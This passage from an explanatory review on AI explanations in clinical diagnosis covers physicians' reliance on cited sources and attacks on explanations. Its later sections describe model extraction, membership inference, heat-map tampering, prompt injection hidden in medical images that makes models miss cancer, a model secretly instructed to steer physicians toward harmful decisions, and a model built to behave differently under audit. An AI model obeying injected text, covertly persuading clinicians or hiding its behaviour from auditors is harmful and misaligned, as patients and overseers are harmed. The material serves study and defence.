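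The physicians adopted CORA's right answers in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and resisted its wrong answers in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right. Both rates varied greatly with the physician's opinion of the citations.

| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resistance rate | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

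When physicians thought a passage supported CORA's answer, they switched to that answer in 77% of the cases where it was right, and gave up their own right answer in 65% of the cases where CORA was wrong. That difference could be due to chance. When they found no support, the figures were 34% and 8%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The physicians therefore distinguished CORA's right answers from its wrong ones mainly when they found its citations unconvincing.

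The physicians' ratings did give some indication of when CORA was wrong. Physicians found no supporting passage in 25 of the 48 cases (52%) where CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, compared with 50 of the 171 (29%) where CORA was right and the physician had been wrong. Treating the lack of a supporting passage as a warning would catch about half of these errors, but would also flag almost three in ten of these correct answers.

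When an AI is accurate, using a warning this weak to decide when to follow it gives lower average accuracy than always following it. In 219 cases, either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. The physicians' final answers were right in 141 of these cases. They would have been right in 146 if they had followed CORA only when they judged a passage supportive, and in 171 if they had always followed it, though they would then have caught none of its errors.

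Supportive-looking citations may not be what caused physicians to abandon right answers, because the study did not assign the level of support at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so they may have read its sources more generously if they already believed the answer than if they distrusted it. Their ratings would then partly reflect a decision they had already made. The researchers reminded participants at every rating to judge the citations separately from the answer, but the reminders may not have been enough.

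Their data could provide a better test. Three physicians rated the passages for 192 of the questions, so the researchers could classify each set of citations by two physicians' ratings and check whether the third still gave up right answers more often. Chanda and colleagues combined the three ratings only to study CORA's accuracy. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where a majority found a supporting passage and 65.8% of those where a majority found none, so the link between support and accuracy does not depend on one physician's beliefs.

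The counts for resistance are also small. The 95% interval is 17% to 53% for the 8 of 23, and 79% to 100% for the 23 of 25. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

The study also doesn't show how much the citations contributed to the gain in accuracy, because no physician saw CORA's answer without them. Some of the gain may have come from physicians thinking about the question a second time. Retrieval raised Llama-4 Scout's own accuracy on this kind of question by only 1.4 percentage points. The researchers used only the 45.5% of questions for which the search had found enough evidence, so CORA's citations may be worse in ordinary use.

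Fok and Weld would object to calling the 15 lost answers overreliance. They think reliance is appropriate when the AI is more likely than the person to be right, whatever the outcome in a particular case. In the 144 cases where a physician disagreed with a CORA answer that seemed supported, and one of them was right, CORA was right 121 times. Switching to CORA's answer was therefore a reasonable policy, although it failed in the other 23 cases. This is a fair defence of the physicians, but hospitals want an explanation that helps clinicians recognise those 23 cases.

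The session took an estimated 20 to 30 minutes, or about 75 to 113 seconds per question. The software highlighted the relevant sentences in the citations. Reading citations could take longer on a ward, where a physician may have to open a guideline and find the sentence herself.

### How often citations support the claims

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation. An ordinary list of links lets the reader answer only the first, and not always reliably.

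There are now several measurements of how well the sources that language models cite support their statements. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a tool called SourceCheckup and applied it to seven language models, using 800 medical questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of responses. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported.

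Newer models are much better at producing a relevant source, but the source often supports only part of the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and asked them 222 questions answerable from those sections. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Software checked that the quotation was in the guideline, and a language model judged whether it supported the whole claim. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing the judging model's verdicts, and largely agreed with them.

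The last column below counts the claims fully supported by the attached quotations or by other text in the sections the model had read.

| Model | Claims with an accurate quotation | Claims the quotations fully supported | Claims with full support available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
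| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In most of the failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5, for example, wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy to lower her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation confirmed the dose and the purpose but not the twelfth week. In another case, GLM-5.2 gave doses for two statins, but its quotation named only the drugs. A clinician glancing at either quotation would see the right drug and the right disease, and could easily miss that the quotation didn't support the detail she was about to act on.

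Long claims need more evidence, but even among claims of similar length, the Claude models did worse than GPT-5.4. The last column suggests the larger models' main problem was choosing quotations, since the missing evidence was usually in text they had already read. Explicitly telling the models to support every point improved most of them but didn't close the gap. The questions were easier than real ones in one respect, because the researchers knew the guidelines contained the answers.

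Even when a quotation supports every word of a claim, the claim may not apply to the patient. A guideline may be correct that a drug treats a disease, but the patient may have a different disease or a reason not to take the drug. Chanda and colleagues suspect that this kind of source misled the physicians in their study because it matched the topic without establishing the answer.

Splitting an answer into single claims may make gaps in the evidence easier to see. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a system that does this and links each claim to a guideline passage. The paper cites a randomised study in which clinicians trusted recommendations in this form much more than recommendations with conventional explanations. Greater trust would be a benefit only if the clinicians also rejected claims that failed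 the check, which trust ratings don't measure.

Checking a whole answer thoroughly is slow. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* (2026), evaluating and fact-checking the models' answers took 10 to 60 minutes per review. The people checking were summarizing published research. An emergency physician deciding about a chest drain does not have that long.

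### Images to match against the patient's

For images, confirmed examples can play the role that quotations play for text. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed physicians the AI's diagnosis with four X-rays on which other physicians had confirmed that disease. A safe decision requires both factors in the name. The software has to retrieve the right images, and the physician has to recognise the same disease in her patient. If the AI wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax, the four examples should look different from her patient's X-ray.

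The study's 69 participants, 25 of them radiologists, each read 12 chest X-rays and chose from 14 possible findings. The AI was right about eight of the X-rays and wrong about four.

| Shown with the X-ray | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four confirmed examples | 69% | 27% |

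The examples may have helped when the AI was right, but each figure has a margin of error of about 12 points or more, and the effect of the AI being right or wrong did not differ significantly between the formats. When the AI was wrong, physicians with examples did no better than those who saw the diagnosis alone. The 70% that the paper reports as the method's overall accuracy covers only the cases where the AI was right. Weighted over all 12 X-rays, accuracy was about 55% with examples and 52% with either of the other forms of AI help.

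The data cannot establish Solomon and colleagues' inference from the last column that physicians fell back on their own expertise when the AI was wrong. Physicians without AI were right about only 24% of those X-rays, so, like the primary care physicians who judged skin images, they had few right answers that wrong advice could change. The study did not record physicians' answers before the advice, so a resistance rate cannot be calculated.

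The examples seemed most useful to physicians who were unsure of their answer. In that group, accuracy was about 30% with the examples, 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with a heat map. These figures are approximate, cover only a subgroup and were given without confidence intervals.

The four images show only the disease the AI has suggested. Adding examples of the main alternatives, such as a skin fold, would let the physician compare them, although displaying any image of another patient carries some risk to privacy.

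### The system's record on similar cases

A clinician who cannot check a diagnosis may still be able to judge how far to rely on it. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested a display of the AI's past accuracy on cases like the current one. They recruited 272 members of the public, not clinicians, and asked them to use details such as age, education and working hours to predict whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right about 32 of the 40.

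The researchers produced the display by training a second model, a decision tree, to predict where the first would make mistakes. The tree groups people by their characteristics, and the software shows the AI's accuracy for the relevant group, such as 82.5%. The emergency physician might see an equivalent warning, such as "This system was correct for 55% of past patients with a chest drain." She could use it without knowing how the model works.

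| Information shown | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Answer and confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Most of their improvement came from following the AI more often when it was right. Across all the AI's wrong answers, neither display significantly reduced how often participants followed it.

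That average combines two opposite effects, because the researchers had chosen the eight wrong answers so that half came with a low figure and half with a misleadingly high one. Showing the record on similar cases multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by 0.55 when the figure was low and by 1.88 when it was high. For example, if people who saw only the answer followed it 70% of the time, those who also saw the record would follow it 56% of the time when the figure was low and 81% when it was high. Confidence scores had the same two effects.

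When the AI was wrong but confident, participants in the original study who saw its record on similar cases followed it more often than those who saw no figure. They followed it somewhat less often than participants who saw confidence scores, but that difference was not significant. These results point against the claim in a later article on clinical use, *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), that the record is especially valuable in such cases.

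The value of such a display therefore depends on how often its figure is low when the AI is wrong. When predicting whether the AI would be right, the decision tree was correct only 66% of the time, on data where guessing would give 50%. A hospital would also need the confirmed diagnoses of many past patients, and its software would have to group them by the feature that causes the errors. If the groups depended only on age and sex, the record would not reveal a fault involving chest drains. Participants in the experiment also learned after every decision whether they had been right, whereas clinicians often never find out.

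### AI as second opinion and critic

An AI can examine the clinician's reasoning as well as present its own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), instructed GPT-4 to do both. The clinician and the AI each analysed a written case. The system then combined their diagnoses in a table, marked who had suggested each one, and summarised the evidence for and against it. The AI gave its analysis before the clinician in one group and after the clinician in the other.

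The trial included 70 physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, who completed 254 cases. Graders who did not know the source of each answer awarded points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when it answered second. The difference between the two orders was not significant. The AI alone averaged 87% (the 90% in the abstract appears to be the median).

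The trial cannot show whether the critique helped physicians catch the AI's errors, because the scores give partial credit and the paper does not separate cases where the AI was wrong. When physicians had committed to an answer and then read the AI's, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. No group saw the AI's analysis without the critique, so the gain may have come from the analysis alone. Everett and colleagues note that physicians in an earlier trial showed no significant gain from unmodified GPT-4 on the same cases, but those physicians also had less experience with such tools.

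The AI's analysis was less independent than the design intended, even though the researchers had told it to disregard the physician's answer. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, and in 3% when the AI had. If the emergency physician types "pneumothorax" and the AI then agrees, she may mistake a repetition of her own opinion for independent confirmation. A developer could prevent this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives hers, and hiding the result until she has answered.

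One exchange in the transcripts fits the verification argument. The AI said that a patient had a fever, and a participant objected that the case description did not say so. The recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold for fever, and the AI withdrew the statement. The participant could catch this error because the evidence was one number in a text she had already read.

Cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI went first and 688 seconds when the physician did. The difference became significant only after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. Both averages exceed ten minutes per case, and the paper gives no comparable time for physicians working without AI.

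### Committing to an answer and judging the AI

Asking clinicians to answer first is one of several techniques, called cognitive forcing, that discourage people from accepting the AI's answer without thinking. Zana Buçinca and colleagues studied these techniques in 2021 as a way to reduce overreliance. According to Fok and Weld, the techniques improve accuracy but make decisions slower, more effortful or less satisfying. They suggest that easily verified explanations could reduce these drawbacks.

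Committing to an answer first does not seem to be enough to stop clinicians from abandoning a right one. Every physician in the CORA study had answered first, and they still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. In the experiments with skin images, answering first made no significant difference to final accuracy.

Another approach is to ask clinicians whether the AI is right. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested this approach with 20 Japanese physicians. Each had three minutes per case to read a patient's history and an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, then name up to three diagnoses of their own. The AI's list contained the right diagnosis in 10 of the 20 cases. Half of the physicians also had to say, for each case, whether they thought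 the list contained the right diagnosis.

The question did not improve physicians' diagnoses. Those who answered it were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others, and the difference was not significant. This may be because they trusted the lists too often. They correctly identified 87 of the 100 lists that contained the right diagnosis, but only 36 of the 100 that did not. Overall, they judged that about three quarters of the lists contained the right diagnosis, when only half did.

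Physicians made the correct diagnosis more often when they had judged the list correctly (54.5% versus 20.8%), but better judgement of the AI would not necessarily have improved their diagnoses. Most of the correctly judged lists contained the answer, which made the diagnosis easier to find. The study was small, and the physicians received no new evidence about the AI's reliability; asking clinicians to judge an answer does little good if they have no means of judging it.

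Telling clinicians how accurate the system is may not help much either. In the income experiment, participants who knew that the AI was right 80% of the time followed it more often, but they did not score significantly higher than people without AI. Clinicians also form their own impressions of an AI's ability. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians evaluated case analyses by several language models. Their view of a model's ability rose with its benchmark scores, but by less and less at higher scores, so they may hardly notice the difference between a good model and a better one.

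Experience with a tool may also raise acceptance. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the share of physicians open to using AI for complex reasoning rose from 91% to 99% after a session of about an hour. Neither study compared the effects of familiarity and accuracy on clinicians' trust, so it is unclear which matters more.

### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

In 2023 Tim Miller proposed that an AI should present the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. The clinician then has no recommendation to accept or fixate on. Fok and Weld describe this as a form of cognitive forcing, because she has to weigh the options herself. It also meets their condition for the maze with three exits, since she can compare the candidates instead of inspecting only one.

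The display might show the emergency physician two possible explanations for the line on the image, a pneumothorax and a skin fold, and where to look to distinguish them. If the line continues outside the ribcage or lung markings extend beyond it, a skin fold is more likely. If the line follows the curve of the lung and the space beyond it is empty, a pneumothorax is more likely. The chest drain would not count as evidence for either, because it shows only that someone has already treated the patient. The physician could check each of these points on the image, including those against the diagnosis she first favoured.

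The approach depends on the system including the right diagnosis among its options, and the ranked lists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues sometimes omitted it. Clinicians might be more critical of a list without a ranking and with opposing evidence, but they could still assume it is complete.

Everett and colleagues came closest to testing this idea clinically, using a table of evidence that GPT-4 produced. The physicians saw the table alongside the AI's ranked diagnoses, so they still had a recommendation to follow. A direct test would compare the same evidence with and without the recommendation, and count how often clinicians reach the right diagnosis when the recommendation is wrong.

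## What explanations reveal to attackers, and how they can be tampered with

Similar cases, cited guidelines and detailed reasons give a clinician something to check, but other people may see them too. An explanation can help a competitor copy the model, or expose a patient's data. Someone who can change an image or a referral letter may also be able to change the diagnosis, the explanation or both, in which case the clinician would be checking the AI against false evidence.

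### Who the attackers could be

| Attacker | What they can see or change | What they may want |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | A public version of the system, or an explanation that somebody forwarded or stole | Private facts about a patient, or a ransom |
| Competitor | Answers and explanations for any image sent through a paid account | A copy of the model |
| Clinic that earns more from some diagnoses | The images and letters it sends to a hospital or insurer | A diagnosis that justifies payment, with a convincing reason |
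| Hospital insider | Stored reports, archived images and perhaps the software's settings | Data to sell, or a different result |

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. It found that calling a system closed because its internal numbers are secret is misleading, since its explanations may disclose much of the same information. Even when the system doesn't show them an explanation, some attackers construct their own from its answers, and others obtain a report about another patient.

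### Copying the model

Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers and explanations. Suppose a hospital's software calculates a sepsis score as

score = 10 × lactate + 0.5 × heart rate

and a competitor wants to find the two weights, 10 and 0.5. A patient with a lactate of 4 and a heart rate of 100 scores 90. That answer alone does not settle the weights, because 20 and 0.1 would also give 90. The competitor needs a second patient, and in general as many patients as there are inputs.

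A gradient explanation shows how fast the score changes with each input. For this model, the gradient is (10, 0.5) for every patient, so a single explanation reveals both weights. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) makes the same argument for a one-layer network that reads small images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so an attacker needs 784 plain answers to recover the weights, but only one gradient.

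A network with a hidden layer behaves like a patchwork of linear models. Within each patch, the gradient again shows the effect of every input at once. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a network with d inputs and h hidden units and under some conditions on its weights, about h × log h queries with gradients are enough to build an equivalent model. Without gradients, an attacker needs at least about d × h queries. With 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 460 queries with gradients instead of 78,400 without.

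They also trained copies of larger networks, for which they had no proof.

| Network copied | Queries with plain answers | Queries with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 1,000 | 10 |
| Small image network, everyday objects | 10,000 | 100 |
| Two larger networks, everyday objects | About ten times as many as with gradients | |

The saving shrank as the networks grew, and networks for chest X-rays are at least as large as those in the last row. A Grad-CAM overlay also contains much less information than a gradient, because it has only a few hundred cells. So copying a hospital's image classifier from its heat maps would probably be much harder than copying the digit network. In one attack that Oksuz and colleagues describe, gradients reduced the queries needed for a copy with 81% accuracy from 20 million to 2.5 million. An account that sent 1,000 images a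 day would need almost seven years to send 2.5 million.

Models whose input is a short list of numbers are much more exposed. Oksuz and colleagues report closely copying a small breast cancer model with 100 queries. Another attack used counterfactual explanations, which state a small change to the inputs that would reverse the answer, such as "low risk if lactate were below 2". Each one shows where the model's answer changes, and researchers used them to reconstruct some decision trees exactly.

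Model theft usually harms the developer most, since they may have spent years on the model. It can also harm patients indirectly, because an attacker can search the copy for weaknesses without the hospital seeing the queries. There is little left to steal from a concept bottleneck with published weights, because its developer has already chosen to let clinicians and auditors read how it turns concepts into a diagnosis.

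### Why developers withhold the reasoning

Language models are too large to copy by solving for their weights, but a competitor can train another model to imitate their output. This is called distillation, and written reasoning makes it more effective. If the original model follows the answer "pneumothorax" with 400 words about the lung edge, the drain and the alternatives, the second model can learn how to get from the findings to the answer as well as the answer itself. DeepSeek openly used this method to make smaller versions of its own R1 model, one of which was among the six models in the experiment by Bolla and colleagues on cited concepts.

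Developers therefore often keep the full reasoning private and show users a summary. When OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model in 2024, it named competitive advantage as one reason.

The summary puts the clinician one step further from the model's computation. In Young's experiments, final answers mentioned hints far less often than the working texts did, and a summary could leave them out too. If the summary mentions only a lung edge, the emergency physician cannot tell whether the model also wrote that it was relying on the referral letter.

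A developer could protect its model without hiding the full reasoning from everyone. For example, it could let a hospital's safety team read the reasoning under a contract that forbids using it for training. The team could then check whether the summaries omit important influences, although the physician would still have only the summary when making her decision.

### Finding out who was in the training data

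Membership inference means working out from a model's outputs whether a given person's record was in its training data. This can reveal private information. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, for example, anyone who learns that a man's record was in the training data learns that he has HIV.

Explanations can help an attacker work out whether a patient was in the training data, because models tend to be surer about patients they have already seen. In a simple model that gives a probability p, the gradient for each input is that input's weight multiplied by p × (1 − p). That factor is 0.24 when the model is 60% sure and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so the gradients in the second patient's explanation are about 24 times smaller. Unusually small gradients are therefore a sign that the patient may have been in the training data.

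Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether an attacker could use a model's explanations to tell if a record was in its training data. They used six datasets, two of them from hospitals. In each test, half of the records came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Texas hospital stays | Diabetic patients |
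|---|---|---|
| Features in each record | 6,170 | 127 |
| Model's accuracy on training patients | 98% | 64% |
| Model's accuracy on new patients | 52% | 61% |
| Did gradient explanations reveal membership? | Yes, better than guessing | No |

The Texas model had largely memorised its training patients, while the diabetes model was about as accurate on new patients as on its training patients. A hospital can measure this difference in accuracy before it releases any explanations. The number of features also matters. In Shokri and colleagues' experiments with artificial data, explanations revealed almost nothing about whether a record was in the training data when records had fewer than about 100 features.

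When the attacks worked, the model's probabilities, like its explanations, revealed whether a record was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues found no sign that explanations helped an attacker who could also measure the model's error on each record. Hiding the explanations but still displaying the probabilities might therefore do little to protect patients.

With two other kinds of explanation, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many slightly altered inputs), attackers did no better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues suspect this is because both methods test the model on altered inputs unlike any real patient. They consider this a flaw, because a good explanation should reflect when a model has memorised a patient. Here, a more faithful explanation may also be less private.

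The attacks on image data failed in these tests, but a later method succeeded. According to Oksuz and colleagues, it ranked a randomly chosen training image above a randomly chosen outside image more than 91% of the time. But when it was limited to wrongly flagging 0.1% of outside images, it found only 2.2% to 3.7% of the training images. If 1,000 of a city's 100,000 residents were in the training data, an attacker with a 3% detection rate and the same 0.1% error rate would correctly flag 30 of them and wrongly flag 99 other people. The risk is greater when the attacker starts with a short list of likely patients, and people with unusual records are easier to identify.

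Oksuz and colleagues also describe a study of recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG), in which counterfactual explanations raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. *DeepLeak* (2026), a broader study of 15 explanation methods, found up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier attacks of this kind had shown. Measurements from older attacks can therefore understate how much an explanation leaks.

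### Similar cases and the current patient's data

A display of similar cases can expose patients much more directly, because it shows their records. Shokri and colleagues tested a method that explains a prediction by showing the training records that influenced it most. They trained a simple model on 2,000 of the diabetic patients and requested an explanation for each. When the method displayed five records, the patient's own record was among them 63% of the time. When it displayed only one, that record was the patient's own 33% of the time. The flat explanations had revealed nothing about patients from the same dataset.

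With five records displayed, the method revealed all the records of children aged 10 or under, who made up 0.2% of the data. Each training set included only about four of these children, so the exact proportion revealed is uncertain. But unusual patients in general are more exposed because they have few near neighbours, so each one's record strongly influences predictions about similar patients.

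A display based on distance can be even more revealing. An X-ray in the archive is at distance zero from itself, so submitting it puts it first in the list unless the software excludes exact matches. Even with that exclusion, the screen would still show other patients' images. A developer could instead build the archive from teaching cases whose patients agreed to their use, but it would then contain fewer rare diseases, for which a clinician may most need examples.

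An explanation can also disclose facts about the patient it describes, even if that patient was never in the training data. Suppose the linear sepsis model is explained with a SHAP bar chart, and the average patient has a lactate of 1.5. Each bar is the weight multiplied by the patient's distance from the average. If the lactate weight is 10, a bar of 30 points means the patient's lactate is 1.5 + 30 ÷ 10, or 4.5. Anyone who knows the model can work out the blood result from the chart. Oksuz and colleagues report that researchers also recovered approximate inputs from explanations of more complex models, including ones on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. In other studies, heat maps helped attackers reconstruct the original image, and explanations revealed people's race or sex even when the model had not received that information.

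Written reasoning can state private details outright, so no one has to calculate them. A language model that has read the whole referral letter might mention the patient's HIV treatment or a history of abuse while discussing his X-ray. If the physician pastes that text into a report for an employer or insurer, the recipient learns details that a heat map would not contain. Oksuz and colleagues found little research on privacy attacks against explanations from language models, so nobody has a good estimate of how often this could happen. Hospitals can reasonably treat every stored explanation as part of the medical record.

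### Changing the heat map but not the diagnosis

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that altering an image too slightly for people to notice can change a network's heat map but not its answer. The researchers tested several heat-map methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, on 512 photographs that the network had classified correctly. In one example, the network still recognised a lorry, but the map now highlighted a cloud above it.

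Randomly changing every pixel by up to 8 brightness levels replaced more than 70% of the 1,000 most highlighted pixels, although the overall shape of the map stayed similar. Deliberate changes could move the whole highlighted area. They also affected explanations by example, where on average only two of the five training images that had most influenced an answer stayed in the top five.

An image has tens of thousands of pixels, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one inside the network. These changes can move the image to another patch of the patchwork, where the network gives the same answer but responds to different pixels.

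Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the heat map may be working correctly for both the original and the altered image. It shows what the network is sensitive to, and the alteration has changed that. A map can therefore be faithful and still result from tampering. If someone altered the emergency physician's X-ray so that the heat moved from the chest drain to the top of the lung, an ablation test on the altered image might confirm the map, and only a comparison with the original image would expose the change.

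The researchers worry that a doctor might use such a map to decide where to take a biopsy, but their experiments used everyday photographs and did not include Grad-CAM. An attacker would also need to change the image file after the scan, and someone with that access might prefer to change the diagnosis. Moving the heat map would be most useful to an attacker who already wants the diagnosis the AI gives, such as a clinic trying to convince an insurer that the diagnosis is right.

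A dishonest developer could also build a model to produce acceptable explanations during an audit while behaving differently in use.

### Instructions hidden in images and records

In prompt injection, an attacker hides text in a document or image, and a language model treats that text as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need to know how the model works internally, and can change both the diagnosis and the reasons given for it.

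In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested whether inserted instructions could make four models overlook cancer. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including scans, skin photographs, endoscope views and microscope slides. They made 594 attempts, placing the instruction in the image, in an earlier image or in the accompanying text.

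| Model | Missed the cancer without injection | Missed the cancer with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Text that was hard for people to notice because it was faint or small worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text was much less effective on the two Claude models. All four models date from 2024, so these results may not apply to current models.

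Zhang, Qadir and colleagues found the same weakness in somewhat newer models (*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, 2026). They asked the models questions about 100 short surgical videos, such as whether there was bleeding. Text shown throughout the video reduced accuracy from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL. The attacks made models miss real bleeding and also report bleeding that was not there.

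They also asked the models to describe the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict on ten videos with bleeding. When the videos contained injected text, the models gave wrong descriptions as well as wrong verdicts. GPT-o4-mini-high, for example, was right about the quantity in only 33% of its answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the injection disrupted the models' perception, not just their final answer. But the experiment cannot establish this, because a model that had already adopted the injected answer could have written the same false observations to match it.

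In either case, the reasoning matches the false verdict, so a surgeon can't detect the attack by comparing the two. She would have to compare the reasoning with the video.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning was not a reliable defence. It raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%, and with ten videos, each difference amounts to only one to three videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output sometimes included a warning that text in the video did not match the scene, which would help a surgeon more than another description of the blood.

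Retrieval-augmented models give attackers another route, because they read documents that other people wrote. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) presents a benchmark of 9,697 medical cases, 1,226 of which contain an attack. In 582 of these, the attack is in a retrieved document, such as a false guideline update. Each of these 582 cases starts with the document already retrieved, so the benchmark does not measure how hard it would be to get one into a hospital's library.

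This kind of attack could defeat citation checks. If a false guideline recommends the wrong dose, the model can quote it word for word, and software that compares the claim with the quotation will find no mismatch. Physicians in the CORA experiment often gave up right answers when a source seemed to support the wrong one, even though the source was genuine. Clinicians would also need to know that the document is authentic.

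Lee and colleagues grade the harm in each response from 0 to 4 and report moderate and severe harm separately. Across 13 models, defences that reduced the number of successful attacks did not always reduce the number of severely harmful answers. The absolute rates call for caution because another language model graded the responses and produced unusable output for about 27% of the attacks, and the researchers counted those cases as unsafe.

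### Whether clinicians would notice

Clusmann and colleagues suggest that human experts should check critical decisions. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (October 2026), Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues tested how well such a check works when the AI has been instructed to mislead. They asked 225 physicians from 42 countries to make decisions about patients with serious brain conditions, the physicians' own field. Each physician worked with the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer the physician towards the correct options and the other towards harmful ones.

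| | Helpful instructions | Harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the misleading AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians suspected systematic steering.

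The cases were anonymised records, not patients in the physicians' care. The attack was also stronger than most prompt injections would be, because the researchers controlled the model's instructions for the whole conversation, while a line of text in an X-ray gives an attacker less control. But the misleading AI could adapt its arguments to each physician's replies and give a reason for each harmful step. In most experiments on explanations, the AI's errors are accidental. These results suggest that physicians are much worse at resisting errors that come with deliberate persuasion.

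### What has happened in hospitals

Researchers carried out all of the attacks described so far, in simulations or on their own data. The incidents that hospitals reported in autumn 2026 instead involved staff putting patients' data into AI tools without permission.

- Johns Hopkins informed 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded data to an unapproved tool, as Diaz (2026) reports in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*.
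- At Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, staff entered record numbers, examination dates and clinical information from radiology into AI tools over ten days in June, according to 葉 (2026), in *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料*. The data did not include names.
- An employee at a mental health facility in Washington State used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries that included patients' names, diagnoses and medication. The state notified the families of 12 patients.
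- Another American provider blocked a decision-support tool after a physician entered information from more than 100 records, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026).

None of these incidents involved an attacker or depended on an explanation. In a survey that 葉 cites, 20% of hospital staff admitted using unauthorised AI tools, so such use is the more immediate risk to patients' privacy. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reports a similar concern about AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf.

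The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that none have happened. A hospital usually discovers a forbidden upload from its records, but a successful prompt injection looks like an ordinary wrong diagnosis. If most physicians notice nothing unusual about an AI with harmful instructions, few would report it.

### Defences and their costs

No single defence covers every attack.

| Defence | What it can prevent | Cost or gap |
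|---|---|---|
| Access by role | Leaks from stored explanations | Staff outside the chosen roles cannot check the reasons |
| Query limits | Copying that needs many queries | An attacker can use several accounts |
| Noise added to explanations | Some membership inference | Explanations become less accurate |
| Noise added during training | Learning much about any one training patient | Diagnoses and explanations can both get worse |
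| Input checks | Some prompt injection | Disguised text gets through, and useful text may not |

Restricting access by role takes little work and directly addresses the risk from stolen or forwarded reports. A physician might see the full explanation for her own patient, a researcher only the diagnosis, and an auditor the model's weights but no patient names. Restricting access does not stop attackers who construct their own explanations from the model's diagnoses alone.

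Query limits work best when an attacker needs many images to copy the model. A limit of 1,000 images a day would seriously delay an attacker who needs 2.5 million, but it would not affect one who needs 10 or 100. A limit low enough to stop the second attacker would also stop the hospital from using the system.

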